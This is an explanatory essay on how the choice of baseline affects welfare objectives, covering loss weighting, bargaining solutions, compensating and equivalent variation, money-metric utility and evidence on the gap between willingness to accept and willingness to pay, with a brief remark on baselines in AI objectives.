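# Choosing the reference point for measuring gains and losses in welfare objectives

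## What a reference point does in a welfare objective

A reference point, or baseline, is the state from which someone measures gains and losses. When the police return a stolen bicycle, the owner has gained a bicycle relative to yesterday, when she had none, but has gained nothing relative to the week before the theft. Economists face this choice of reference point when they value a new regulation or the damage from an oil spill, courts when they set compensation, and negotiators when they ask what each side would have without a deal. Anyone who gives an AI system the aim of making people better off faces it too.

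Changing the reference point reverses how some welfare objectives rank the available plans and leaves the rankings of others unchanged. It is possible to say fairly exactly which objectives are affected.

### Utility, indifference and the objective

Utility is a number that represents how well a person's life goes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat it as an index of lifetime well-being that includes enjoyment, health, length of life, liberty and good relationships. They distinguish it from the person's preferences, since people can be poorly informed, irrational, or more concerned for others than for themselves.

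A person is indifferent between two states when both give her the same utility. For example, she might be as well off in a flat near work as in a flat an hour away with £300 more to spend each month. Economists use indifference whenever they put a price on a change, because that price is the amount of money that would make the two states equal in utility.

A welfare objective scores outcomes by how well they serve the people affected, and a planner or an AI system tries to maximise that score. It is usually written as $W(U_1(x), \ldots, U_n(x))$, where $x$ is the outcome and $U_i(x)$ is the utility that person $i$ gets from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* traces this form to the economists Bergson and Samuelson. In the simplest case, the utilitarian one, $W$ is the sum of the utilities. *What is the public's social welfare function?*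 (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports a survey of 2,068 people in the UK about how to weigh one person's life satisfaction against another's. The median answer was close to adding up the square roots of people's utilities instead, which makes a one-point improvement for the least satisfied count roughly twice as much as the same improvement for the most satisfied.

Neither of these rules includes gains or losses, which enter a welfare objective because of how people seem to experience their fortunes. Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure*, repeat an illustration by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which Jack and Jill each have 5 million today, but yesterday Jack had 1 million and Jill had 9 million. Hardly anyone would expect them to be equally happy. Valuing outcomes by their distance from a reference point, as well as by what they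 contain, is called reference dependence.

In cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people choose under risk, the reference point divides outcomes into losses below it and gains at or above it, and by convention has a value of zero. According to *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026), possible reference points include the status quo, an expected outcome and a satisfaction level, and they may differ between people and situations. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, adds past consumption and goals.

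These are all hypotheses about how people think, whereas the baseline in a welfare objective is chosen by whoever writes the objective. That person may copy the reference point people use, or may have a reason to use a different one, for instance when people have grown used to bad treatment.

### Status quo, no action, entitlement

Suppose a nurse earns £20 an hour, and her contract guarantees a rise to £21 in January. The national agreement for her grade entitles her to £22, which the hospital has never paid. Under a new pay scheme, the hospital pays her £21.50 in January.

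Her pay is the same under all three baselines, but her measured gain or loss differs. The status-quo baseline is the state before the change, and relative to it she has gained £1.50. The no-action baseline is the state that would have come about without the scheme. She would have got £21 anyway, so relative to that baseline she has gained 50p. The entitlement baseline is the state a person has a legal or moral claim to, whether or not it has ever held, and relative to it she is 50p short.

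The status quo and the no-action baseline coincide only if nothing else was going to change, but official guidance has tended to treat them as the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, EPA (2010), describe the baseline as "the current state of the world" in one paragraph and as the world without the regulation in another, though they allow for less common cases in which the two differ. The current edition, EPA (2024), lists how analysts specify the baseline among the choices that can have "a profound impact on analytic outcomes".

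*Baseline* (2003), a presentation to a team of damage assessors, defines the baseline under US pollution damage rules as the condition a natural resource would be in today if the spill had never happened. This may differ from its condition the day before the spill, because other, lawful events may have changed the place since then.

An entitlement can be far from both. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts a case by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who distinguished a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what morality requires). A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, since the slave can end up better off than on a normal morning, but a threat relative to the moral one, since the owner should neither beat him nor keep him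 as a slave. Economists who study fair division use a milder entitlement, which is that when people share goods that nobody produced, no one should end up worse off than with an equal share. Losses are then measured from the equal share, even if the goods were never divided equally.

### Why the baseline drops out of a plain sum

Suppose a town council has to choose between two timetables for a bus with two riders, Ruth and Omar. Plan X gives Ruth a utility of 10 and Omar 4, written (10, 4). Plan Y gives (7, 6). Today's timetable gives (8, 4). The operator's licence requires it to serve both ends of the route equally well, which would give (6, 6).

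Add up the utilities and X comes to 14, Y to 13. Now measure from today's timetable. Under X Ruth gains 2 and Omar stays where he is, for a total of 2. Under Y Ruth loses 1 and Omar gains 2, for a total of 1. Measured from the licence, X gives Ruth a gain of 4 and Omar a loss of 2, which again makes 2, while Y gives Ruth a gain of 1 and leaves Omar level, which makes 1. X leads by one point every time. (The scores match exactly because both baselines happen to add up to 12. A baseline with a higher total would lower both scores by the same amount and leave the gap alone.)

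The general reason takes one line. Write $r_i$ for person $i$'s utility at the baseline. Then

$$\sum_i \left[ U_i(x) - r_i \right] = \sum_i U_i(x) - \sum_i r_i ,$$

and the last term is the same for every outcome $x$, so it cancels whenever the planner compares two outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the result in a more general form: an analyst can shift each person's welfare up or down by a fixed amount, even a different amount for each person, and the utilitarian ranking does not change.

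An objective can be all about gains and losses and still need no baseline. As Blackorby and colleagues explain, utilitarianism only requires comparing what one person gains with what another loses in going from one option to the other. If Ruth gains 3 and Omar loses 2 in going from Y to X, then X is better, and we can tell this without comparing either option to a third state.

The cancellation holds only if the scores are utilities from final outcomes, the objective adds them up with every unit counting the same, and the baseline stays fixed while the planner compares the options.

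### When it matters

The most familiar exception is an objective that gives losses extra weight, for example by counting each point of loss double. Measured from today's timetable, X still scores 2 because nobody loses under it, while Y scores 0 because Ruth's loss of 1 counts as 2 and offsets Omar's gain. Measured from the licence, X scores 0 because Omar's shortfall of 2 counts as 4 and offsets Ruth's gain of 4, while Y scores 1. The council should therefore pick X if the baseline is today's timetable and Y if it is the licence.

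| How the council scores the plans | Baseline | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | None | 14 | 13 | X |
| Gains minus losses | Status quo (8, 4) | 2 | 1 | X |
| Gains minus losses | Entitlement (6, 6) | 2 | 1 | X |
| Gains minus double losses | Status quo (8, 4) | 2 | 0 | X |
| Gains minus double losses | Entitlement (6, 6) | 0 | 1 | Y |

Changing the reference point changes who counts as the loser. Omar gets 4 under plan X in every row of the table, which is no change from today's timetable but a loss of 2 relative to the licence. Ruth's 7 under plan Y is a loss relative to today's timetable but a gain relative to the licence.

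If each point of loss counts $\lambda$ times, X scores $4 - 2\lambda$ measured from the licence and Y scores 1, so in this example Y wins only when $\lambda$ is above 1.5. With a lower weight, the baseline would change the scores but not the decision. Whether losses deserve any extra weight is a separate dispute. A designer who takes a side in it should check what the utilities already include. If Ruth's 7 includes her annoyance at losing the old timetable, doubling her loss counts the annoyance twice.

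Some objectives forbid losses altogether. Under one version of the Pareto principle, a change is acceptable only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Only X passes this test when the baseline is the status quo (today's timetable), and only Y passes when it is the entitlement (the licence). Another rule, from poverty measurement, ranks outcomes by how many people fall below zero, with fewer being better. If zero is set at the baseline, this rule counts losers, and it also favours X from the status quo and Y from the entitlement.

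Multiplying gains has a similar effect. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem picks the option with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. Suppose the operator will scrap the bus unless Ruth and Omar agree on a timetable. Without the bus, Ruth can get a lift from a neighbour, worth 6 to her, and Omar has to walk, worth 3 to him. Their gains are 4 and 1 under X, with a product of 4, and 1 and 3 under Y, with a product of 3, so Nash's solution picks X. If the neighbour moves away and Ruth's fallback drops to 4, the products become 6 for X and 9 for Y, so the solution picks Y, though neither timetable has changed.

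The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nash's solution does not depend on where each person's utility scale has its zero. Moving the zero does not affect the solution because the disagreement point's numbers shift along with those of every other outcome. The baseline still matters, because a change in what actually happens without a deal can change the solution.

Comparing plans by ratios of gains, like comparing them by products, can give a different ranking when the reference point changes. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed comparing each party's gain with the largest gain that party could have hoped for. With Ruth's fallback at 6, X gives her all of her possible gain and Omar a third of his, while Y gives her a quarter of hers and Omar all of his. Neither plan gives them equal shares, but X gives the party with the smaller share more of their possible gain. With Ruth's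 fallback at 4, her share under Y rises to a half, so Y does better by the same standard.

Any curved function of gains will do this, including the square roots that Layard and Oparina found. The square-root rule gives X 5.16 and Y 5.10 when applied to the utilities themselves, but applying it to gains over a baseline of (3, 3) puts Y ahead, 3.73 to 3.65.

Measuring welfare changes in money also requires a baseline. Knetsch and colleagues describe motorists stuck behind an overturned truck. If being stuck is the reference state, clearing the road is a gain, valued at the most they would pay to have it cleared. If the open road is the reference state, clearing it ends a loss, valued at the least they would accept to leave it blocked. These two amounts often differ greatly, so a clean-up can fail a cost-benefit test using one and pass using the other.

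In the remaining case, the action itself changes the baseline. The term $r_i$ becomes $r_i(x)$, which can differ between options, so it no longer cancels even in a plain sum. Suppose the council measures gains from whatever riders are used to, and plan Y begins with a year of poor service that lowers Ruth's idea of normal from 8 to 6. Y now scores 3, with a gain of 1 for Ruth and 2 for Omar, while X scores 2. Y wins only because it lowered Ruth's reference point, even though its final timetable still gives less total utility than X's.

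It is an open question how readily people's reference points move in real life. Collins describes a change worth either plus or minus $10,000 to the same person, depending on whether it beat or missed her expectations, which an announcement can shift. Knetsch and colleagues doubt that harm shifts the reference point as easily as analysts assume. They report a survey in which transport experts and students chose between ending a detour caused by a failed bridge and an equally costly road improvement that saved the same travel time. Both groups overwhelmingly preferred to end the detour, which suggests that they still saw the working bridge as normal. This was one survey about one kind of project, and people may adapt more fully to other losses.

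The designers of AI objectives face the same choice. An instruction to bring about gains or avoid losses is incomplete without a reference point. If the designers do not choose one, the way they wrote the objective will set one by default. A system that acts repeatedly also keeps changing the state of the world, so a reference point tied to the present will move with the system's own actions.

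## Compensating and equivalent variation

The two prices that stranded motorists might put on a cleared road have been called compensating and equivalent variation since the 1940s. Before then, economists mostly measured a buyer's benefit by consumer surplus, as Alfred Marshall had in 1890. They added up the most she would pay for each unit and subtracted what she actually pays. This method assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to her throughout. The assumption fails when a large price cut makes her better off, because an extra pound usually matters less to someone who is better off.

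Ekelund and Hébert (1985), in *Consumer surplus*, describe how John Hicks tried to repair the idea. He asked how much money someone could take from a buyer after a price cut and leave her as well off as she was before it. In 1941 the economist A. Henderson objected that this sum was not Marshall's surplus, and that Hicks's own analysis allowed four different measures, depending on the problem. Hicks conceded the point in 1943 and soon set out a second kind of measure, the amount of money the buyer would need, without the price cut, to be as well off as the cut would have made her. Henderson expected the measures to be so close that the choice between them would not normally matter, a view that Knetsch and colleagues quote and dispute.

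### The two definitions

Hicks's first measure, the compensating variation (CV), is the adjustment to a person's money that would leave her exactly as well off after a change as she was before it. His second, the equivalent variation (EV), is the adjustment that would make her as well off without the change as she would have been with it. Mishan and Quah explain in *Introduction compensating variation* that, for something good, CV is the most she would pay to get it and EV is the least she would accept to go without it.

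Sign conventions for CV and EV differ across papers, so a reader has to check them before comparing figures. The equations below follow Border (2020), *Topics in Demand Theory*, in which both measures are positive when the change makes the person better off and negative when it makes her worse off. A positive CV is therefore money she hands over, and a positive EV is money she receives. Other work uses the opposite signs. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) defines the EV of a price increase as the income one would have to take from the person at the original prices, so a loss is positive. *Empirical Welfare Analysis with Hedonic Budget Constraints* (2024) defines CV as the extra income a person needs to keep her utility where it was, which is also positive for a loss.

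Take a change in the quantity or quality of something people do not buy in shops, such as clean air. Write $U(W, Q)$ for the utility of a person with wealth $W$ who enjoys quality $Q$, and let quality go from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ while her wealth stays at $W$. Then CV and EV are the sums that make these equations true:

$$U(W - CV,\; Q_1) = U(W,\; Q_0)$$

$$U(W + EV,\; Q_0) = U(W,\; Q_1)$$

The right-hand side of each equation is the level of welfare to be matched, and the left-hand side gives the circumstances in which money is paid or received to match it. CV matches the old level of welfare with money paid or received in the new circumstances, and EV matches the new level with money paid or received in the old circumstances. The word "reference" can be confusing here because it can mean either the level or the circumstances.

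Suppose Nadia's utility is her wealth multiplied by the quality of the air where she lives. Her wealth is 100, and a clean-up would raise air quality from 1 to 2, and so her utility from 100 to 200. Her compensating variation (CV), the most she would pay for the clean-up, satisfies $(100 - CV) \times 2 = 100$, so it is 50. Her equivalent variation (EV), the least she would accept to go without it, satisfies $(100 + EV) \times 1 = 200$, so it is 100.

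Both figures are right, but they apply to different decisions. Suppose the clean-up costs 70. If Nadia has to pay for it herself, CV is the relevant measure, and she should refuse because she would end up with wealth of 30 at quality 2, a utility of 60. If a charity has 70 to spend on her and can either clean the air or give her the cash, EV is the relevant measure. The charity should clean the air, because that would bring her utility to 200, while the cash would bring it to 170.

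Nadia cannot pay more than the 100 she has, however good the air gets, but there is no limit on what she might ask for to forgo the improvement. If quality rose to 10, she would pay 90 and ask for 900. Sometimes no finite sum solves the equation, so the measure does not exist. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, give the example of a large increase in someone's current risk of dying, for which no amount of money may be enough.

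### When prices change

For a change in prices, economists use the expenditure function $e(p, u)$, which is the least money a person needs to reach utility $u$ when prices are $p$. Let $p_0$ and $m_0$ be her prices and income before the change and $u_0$ the utility she gets from them, and let $p_1$, $m_1$ and $u_1$ be the same things afterwards. Border gives the two measures as

$$CV = m_1 - e(p_1, u_0)$$

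$$EV = e(p_0, u_1) - m_0$$

CV is her new income minus what it would cost, at the new prices, to live as well as she did before. EV is what it would have cost, at the old prices, to live as well as she does now, minus her old income.

Suppose a man with an income of 100 always spends half of it on food, whatever food costs, and the price of food falls from 4 to 1. Economists call preferences like his Cobb–Douglas, and Border derives their expenditure function. Because he spends half his income on food, the cost of reaching any level of utility is proportional to the square root of the food price, so quartering the price halves the cost. He could now reach his old utility with 50, so his CV is 50. He would have needed 200 to reach his new utility at the old price, so his EV is 100.

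These figures are the same as Nadia's because cheaper food and cleaner air both double what each person gets from a given sum of money, and the definitions do not depend on which change occurred. In *Hicksian Welfare Measures and the Normative Endowment Effect*, Weber (2010) makes the general point that the change can be in a price, a public good or a regulation, provided that more money would make the person better off both before and after it. He adds that the numbers assigned to utilities do not matter, as long as better states get higher numbers. If Nadia's utility were the square of wealth times quality, she would still pay 50 and ask for 100.

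Marshall's consumer surplus for the cheaper food is about 69. Border shows that consumer surplus always falls between CV and EV when the price of one good drops and people buy more of that good as they get richer.

### Four questions about one change

Changes for the better and for the worse each have a CV and an EV, which makes four questions. Knetsch and colleagues sort these by reference state, the state whose level of welfare the money has to match. Nadia's answers come from the equations above, with wealth at 100 each time.

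| Question | Measure | Reference state | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTP to gain the rise from 1 to 2 | CV | Before the change (quality 1) | 50 |
| WTA to forgo the rise from 1 to 2 | EV | After the change (quality 2) | 100 |
| WTA to lose quality, from 2 to 1 | CV | Before the change (quality 2) | 100 |
| WTP to avoid the fall from 2 to 1 | EV | After the change (quality 1) | 50 |

The first question suits a proposal to build a recreation centre in a town that has never had one. The second suits the clean-up of a toxic spill, if residents still think of the place as clean. The third applies when an oil company is about to foul a clean beach. The fourth suits the end of a temporary benefit, such as a free bus that everyone knew would run for one summer.

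In the table, willingness to pay always goes with quality 1 as the reference state and willingness to accept with quality 2, whether the air is about to get better or worse. An analyst who asks Nadia only what she would pay, both to gain the clean air and to keep it, has therefore taken the dirtier state as normal in both cases, perhaps without noticing. Knetsch and colleagues say that nearly all official valuations do this. They would rather choose the measure according to the state people regard as normal, which raises the separate problem of whether that state is the right one to use.

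### Running the change backwards

The table also shows that CV and EV swap places when the change goes into reverse. For the rise in quality, Nadia's CV is 50 and her EV is 100. For the fall, her CV is −100, because she would need to receive 100 to be as well off as before, and her EV is −50, because losing 50 at quality 2 would be just as bad for her as the fall. In symbols,

$$CV(\text{0 to 1}) = -EV(\text{1 to 0})$$

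Fleurbaey and Hammitt state this rule for changes of any kind, and it follows from the definitions. The EV of the fall is the sum that, added to her wealth at quality 2, lowers her utility to what it would be at quality 1. The CV of the rise is the sum that has the same effect when subtracted from that wealth.

So choosing between CV and EV means choosing which end of the change to start from. Someone who objects to using EV for an improvement is objecting to treating the improved state as the starting point.

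Weber found a second link between the measures, which holds without reversing anything. Write $C(W)$ and $E(W)$ for the CV and EV of a given change for a person with wealth $W$. Then

$$C(W) = E\big(W - C(W)\big)$$

$$E(W) = C\big(W + E(W)\big)$$

The two measures are equal if we calculate one of them at a compensated income, which is the person's income after the money has changed hands. Nadia would pay 50 for the clean-up when her wealth is 100. If her wealth were only 50, the amount $E$ she would accept to forgo the same clean-up would satisfy $(50 + E) \times 1 = 50 \times 2$, so $E$ is also 50. The second formula holds too, since she would ask for 100 to forgo the clean-up when her wealth is 100, and would pay 100 to get it when her wealth is 200.

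This is because wealth of 100 at quality 1 and wealth of 50 at quality 2 are equally good for her. Paying her CV for the clean air takes her from the first situation to the second. If she started in the second, giving up the clean air in return for her EV would take her to the first. Both amounts are the difference in wealth between the same two situations, so they must be equal.

Nadia's entire gap between 50 and 100 therefore comes from her wealth. We compared what she would pay with what she would accept at the same wealth of 100, and by either measure she values clean air more when she is richer. Weber shows more generally that if both measures rise with income, EV exceeds CV at any given income, even for a consistent person with no special dislike of losses.

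If people in an experiment ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, that alone does not show they are irrational. On Weber's result, the researcher would have to ask for the second price after adjusting each person's income by the first. If the two prices still differed, wealth could not explain the difference. How large the gap is in practice, and how much of it wealth can explain, are empirical questions.

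### Ranking several options

Both measures correctly show whether a single change makes a person better off. For this reason, Blackorby, Laisney and Schmachtenberg (1994), in *Ethically-consistent welfare prescriptions are reference price-independent*, call them exact, as long as only one individual is involved. When there are several changes to choose from, however, CV can rank them incorrectly.

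Suppose Nadia, with wealth of 100 and quality 1, can have either the clean-up or 60 in cash. The cash would raise her utility to 160 and the clean-up to 200, so she prefers the clean-up. EV gives the same ranking, at 60 for the cash and 100 for the clean-up. CV is also 60 for the cash, since taking back the 60 returns her to where she started, but it is only 50 for the clean-up. A planner who chose the option with the higher CV would therefore give her the cash.

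EV gets this right because it converts both options into wealth at the same quality. The clean-up is as good for Nadia as having 200 at quality 1, and the cash leaves her with 160 at quality 1. CV is instead the payment that would cancel her gain under each option. Each unit of wealth gives her two units of utility when the air is clean but only one when it is dirty, so a smaller payment is enough to cancel the larger gain from the clean-up.

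The same thing happens with prices. The formula for EV, $e(p_0, u_1) - m_0$, uses the old prices and old income for every option, and a higher utility always costs more to reach, so the option with the highest utility has the highest EV. The formula for CV, $m_1 - e(p_1, u_0)$, uses the option's own prices, which can differ between options. The man who spends half his income on food would prefer the price cut to 60 in cash, but his CV is 50 for the price cut and 60 for the cash. Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons by means of money metric utilities*, credit this criticism of CV to Pauwels (1978). CV ranks options correctly when they all lead to the same prices and quality, because it then measures them all on the same basis.

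EV has an advantage only when all the options have the same starting point. Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out that in a sequence of decisions, each starting where the last ended, the reference for EV moves as well. Border also warns that the CVs of successive changes do not generally add up to the CV of the whole change.

An official who keeps a running total of CVs or EVs can report a loss or gain that never happened. If the council cleans Nadia's air and then lets it get dirty again, she ends up where she began, so the total should be zero. But her CVs are 50 for the clean-up and −100 for the decline, which add up to a loss of 50. Her EVs are 100 and −50, which add up to a gain of 50.

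### Money-metric utility

The remedy is to pick one set of reference prices and use it to value every state. The result is called money-metric utility, and it is the least money a person would need, at the reference prices, to be as well off as she is in the state in question. If $v(p, m)$ is the highest utility she can reach with income $m$ at prices $p$, and $p^*$ stands for the reference prices, then money-metric utility is

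$$\mu(p^*; p, m) = e\big(p^*, v(p, m)\big)$$

Border explains why this measure ranks states exactly as the person's own utility does. The reference prices are fixed, and at fixed prices it always costs more to be better off. Any reference prices will work, even ones nobody has ever faced, because changing them changes the amounts of money but not the person's ranking.

Nadia's example uses a reference quality instead of reference prices, so her money-metric utility is the wealth she would need at that quality to be as well off as she is.

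| Nadia's situation | Valued at quality 1 | Valued at quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (wealth 100, quality 1) | 100 | 50 |
| Cash (wealth 160, quality 1) | 160 | 80 |
| Clean-up (wealth 100, quality 2) | 200 | 100 |

The clean-up is a larger gain than the cash in both columns. The EVs, 100 for the clean-up and 60 for the cash, are both gains over the start in the first column. The CVs misranked the options because the clean-up's CV of 50 is its gain in the second column, while the cash's CV of 60 is its gain in the first. Valued at quality 2, as the clean-up's CV is, the cash is a gain of only 30.

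Money-metric utility also gives the round trip a net value of zero. With quality 1 as the reference for both changes, the clean-up is a gain of 100 and the decline is a loss of 100. A planner making decisions over years can therefore keep a consistent account of one person's welfare by choosing a reference and never updating it.

EV can mislead when we compare different people. Suppose Nadia's sister has the same preferences, with wealth of 50 and air of quality 2, so both have a utility of 100. A reform raises both to 200. Nadia's EV is 100, because we measure it at her starting quality of 1, and her sister's is 50, because we measure it at 2. Nadia therefore seems to gain twice as much, even though the sisters are equally well off both before and after the reform.

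Capéau and colleagues found that this kind of error is common in real data. Economists who study work and income treat a person's wage as the price of her free time, and they often use each person's own wage as the reference price. The researchers did the same for single adults in a 2015 Belgian survey, estimating their preferences over income and working hours from characteristics such as sex, age and education. They then compared 920 pairs of people with identical estimated preferences. In 245 pairs, more than a quarter, the measure gave the higher score to the person whose combination of income and hours both would have ranked lower. The exact share depends on how accurately the model estimated preferences, but the existence of the contradiction does not. The researchers prove that using one reference wage for everyone removes it.

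A common reference can still favour one person over another when their preferences differ. Suppose Nadia and Tom both live with air of quality 2. Nadia has wealth of 100, while Tom has 130 and does not care about air quality. With quality 1 as the reference, Nadia's money-metric utility is 200 and Tom's is 130. With quality 2 as the reference, hers is 100 and his is still 130. A planner who wants to help whoever is worse off would help Tom in the first case and Nadia in the second, though their circumstances are the same in both. Capéau and colleagues say that such comparisons are independent of the reference only under very restrictive assumptions about preferences. They argue that the choice of reference should follow from moral principles about how to compare people's welfare, and do not recommend a particular one.

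## How far the two measures differ, and why

Nadia would ask twice as much to forgo clean air as she would pay to get it, and her wealth accounts for the whole difference. Real people show gaps of that size and larger, even for goods as cheap as a coffee mug. In a typical experiment, the researcher gives some people a mug and asks the lowest price they would accept for it (their WTA). Others get no mug and state the most they would pay for one (their WTP).

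Economists have offered three main explanations for the gap between the two measures. People may value the good more when they are richer, the good may have no close substitute, or people may give extra weight to losses. Each explanation predicts large gaps for different goods, so evidence on which goods have large gaps can help us choose between them.

### The size of the gap

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. For each experiment, they divided the average WTA by the average WTP. Across 201 experiments, this ratio had a mean of 7.17 and a median of 2.60. The mean is much higher because a few experiments produced very large ratios. The largest they kept was 113, for a change in the density of trees, and they dropped one of 2,858 from the first round of a study of salmonella in food.

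Later papers quote different means from the 2002 review. Knetsch and colleagues, for example, give 6.7. The review's 1999 manuscript gives 6.71, but only for six experiments that did not report their number of participants, so someone may have copied the wrong line. Whichever mean is correct, the median is a better guide to a typical experiment.

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) analysed the logarithm of the WTA/WTP ratio, which gives extreme results less influence, and found an average ratio of about 3.3.

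The size of the gap depends heavily on the good, as Horowitz and McConnell's averages show.

| Type of good | Mean WTA/WTP | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

The closer a good is to money, the smaller the ratio. When people trade tokens with a fixed cash value, there is no significant gap. Tunçel and Hammitt also found larger gaps for public and non-market goods than for ordinary private ones, with average ratios of about 6.2 for environmental goods and 5.1 for health and safety.

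### Income

The oldest explanation is the income effect. Robert Willig showed in *Consumer's Surplus without Apology* (1976) that for a price change, the percentage gap between CV and EV is roughly the share of the buyer's income that the change is worth, multiplied by her income elasticity, which is the percentage by which her purchases of the good rise when her income rises by 1%. If a price cut is worth 5% of her income and her elasticity is 1, EV will be about 5% higher than CV. Alan Randall and John Stoll extended this approach in 1980 to goods that come in fixed amounts, such as a public park.

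The income effect should produce a large gap only when a lot of money is at stake relative to income, as with a house or a serious illness. For someone with an income of £30,000 and an elasticity of 1, Willig's rule implies a gap of less than a penny for something worth £5.

Weber's formulas allow a more direct test. They imply that as a person's wealth rises by the amount of her WTA, what she would pay for the good climbs from her present WTP to that same WTA. On average, the share of each extra pound that she would put towards the good is

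$$\frac{WTA - WTP}{WTA} = 1 - \frac{WTP}{WTA}$$

For Nadia the share is a half, which is correct, since she would always pay half her wealth to double the quality of her air. But the formula gives absurd results for mugs. Horowitz and McConnell (2000) take it from Robert Sugden and point out, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, that it implies someone with a ratio of 3 would be willing to spend $67 of a $100 lottery win on mugs. The average ratios in the table imply a share of 66% for ordinary private goods and 90% for public goods. Even the median ratio of 2.60 implies 62%.

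Nobody has measured income effects near this size. Horowitz and McConnell found 27 experiments that reported how WTP varied with income, and the effects were small or negative. In the wider literature, a 1% rise in income typically raises WTP by less than 1%, but it would have to raise WTP by at least 80% to explain the observed gaps. Income effects exist, but they can explain very little of the gap in these experiments.

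### Substitutes

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argued that the gap between the two measures can be large, although economists had expected it to be small for every good. When a good comes in a fixed amount, the gap depends on the ratio of the income elasticity to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can replace the good. If the good is hard to replace, this ratio is large, and so is the gap.

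Suppose Nadia can buy a filter for 30 that cleans her air just as well as the council's clean-up would. She would not pay more than 30 for the clean-up, because she could buy the filter instead. She also would not need more than 30 to go without the clean-up, because 30 would pay for the filter. Her WTP and WTA are now both 30, instead of 50 and 100 without the filter.

Now suppose there is no filter, and dirty air keeps her indoors, where she has no use for wealth above 50. In clean air she could enjoy all 100. She would pay up to 50 for the clean-up, but no sum would compensate her for going without it. The gap can therefore be anything from zero to infinity for a perfectly consistent person.

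Hanemann's explanation predicts small gaps for things people can buy in shops and large ones for parks, landscapes and health, which matches the order in the table. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein, 1994) tested this explanation in repeated auctions. WTP and WTA converged for candy bars and mugs, which have close substitutes. For a lower risk of illness from contaminated food, the gap persisted even after repeated participation and full information about the risk.

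However, a lack of substitutes cannot explain why the gaps are all so large, though it may explain why some are larger than others. The formula for the share of extra income applies to anyone with stable preferences, however few substitutes there are. If Nadia is stuck indoors, she would put every extra pound towards clean air, so her share is 100%, which is what the formula should give when no sum would compensate her. People with large gaps in experiments would have to put nearly as large a share of any extra income towards the good, and the measured income effects show that they do not.

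### Loss aversion

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler proposed a different explanation in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). The seller of a mug loses something she has, while the buyer gains something new. If losses count for more than gains, the seller will ask for more than the buyer will pay. Economists call this gap the endowment effect.

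Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the usual model. Let $G$ be the value of the mug as a gain, in pounds, and let each pound of loss count $\lambda$ times. For small sums, the model gives

$$WTA = \lambda G, \qquad WTP = \frac{G}{\lambda}$$

The seller needs enough money to offset the loss of the mug, and the buyer offers less because paying is also a loss. The ratio of the two prices is then $\lambda^2$, so the median ratio of 2.60 would need a $\lambda$ of about 1.6. If buyers do not experience ordinary spending as a loss, they will pay the full $G$, and the ratio is $\lambda$, which would have to be 2.6. Estimating the weight on losses from the gap therefore requires first deciding whether paying counts as a loss.

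Loss aversion predicts a gap between the two measures for mugs even when the shop next door sells them, because the seller is giving up something she owns. It predicts little or no gap for money, or for goods people hold to sell. It also predicts that people's answers will depend on which state they regard as normal.

Knetsch and colleagues report a survey in which Zong and Knetsch put all four questions from the previous section to students at a Chinese university. Each question asked students to value a change between a 5% and a 15% risk of having their bicycles stolen. The researchers set the reference state by describing one of these risk levels as long-standing. Between 31 and 37 students answered each question.

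| Question | Reference risk | Mean answer (yuan) | Median answer (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTP to cut the risk from 15% to 5% | 15% | 20.19 | 12 |
| WTA to forgo the cut | 5% | 46.49 | 30 |
| WTA to put up with a rise from 5% to 15% | 5% | 41.59 | 30 |
| WTP to avoid the rise | 15% | 16.53 | 11 |

The answers differed little with the direction of the change, but they differed greatly between the two WTA questions and the two WTP questions. Nadia's answers followed the same pattern without any loss aversion, so we cannot choose between the explanations from the pattern alone. The size of the gap is evidence against the income effect, which could explain it only if these students would put more than half of any extra money towards bicycle security. However, the questions were hypothetical. The lower risk was also the reference only when students were naming a sum to accept, so we cannot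 tell from this survey how much of the gap came from the reference state and how much from being paid rather than paying.

In *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, Viscusi and Huber (2011) separated the effect of changes in cost from the effect of changes in risk. They asked 4,745 US households to weigh the risk of stomach illness from tap water against the size of their water bill. The usual questions combine a higher bill with a lower risk, or a lower bill with a higher risk. They also asked about cases in which both went up or both went down.

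Most of the gap came from how people weighed changes in the bill. They gave a saving less weight than an equal increase in cost, so they wanted a large saving before they would accept more risk. A rise in risk had a pronounced extra effect only when the bill was falling. The estimated income effects were under a penny. These results support reference dependence, but they suggest that a high WTA for a health risk may partly reflect how little people value a lower bill, and need not mean that they value their health very highly.

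### Do people with larger gaps dislike losses more?

If loss aversion causes the gap, people who are more averse to losses should show larger gaps. Researchers can test this by measuring both loss aversion and the gap in the same people. One way to measure loss aversion is to offer someone a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing some smaller amount, and find the largest loss she would accept. If it is $5, a loss counts about twice as much for her as a gain of the same size, so $\lambda$ is about 2.

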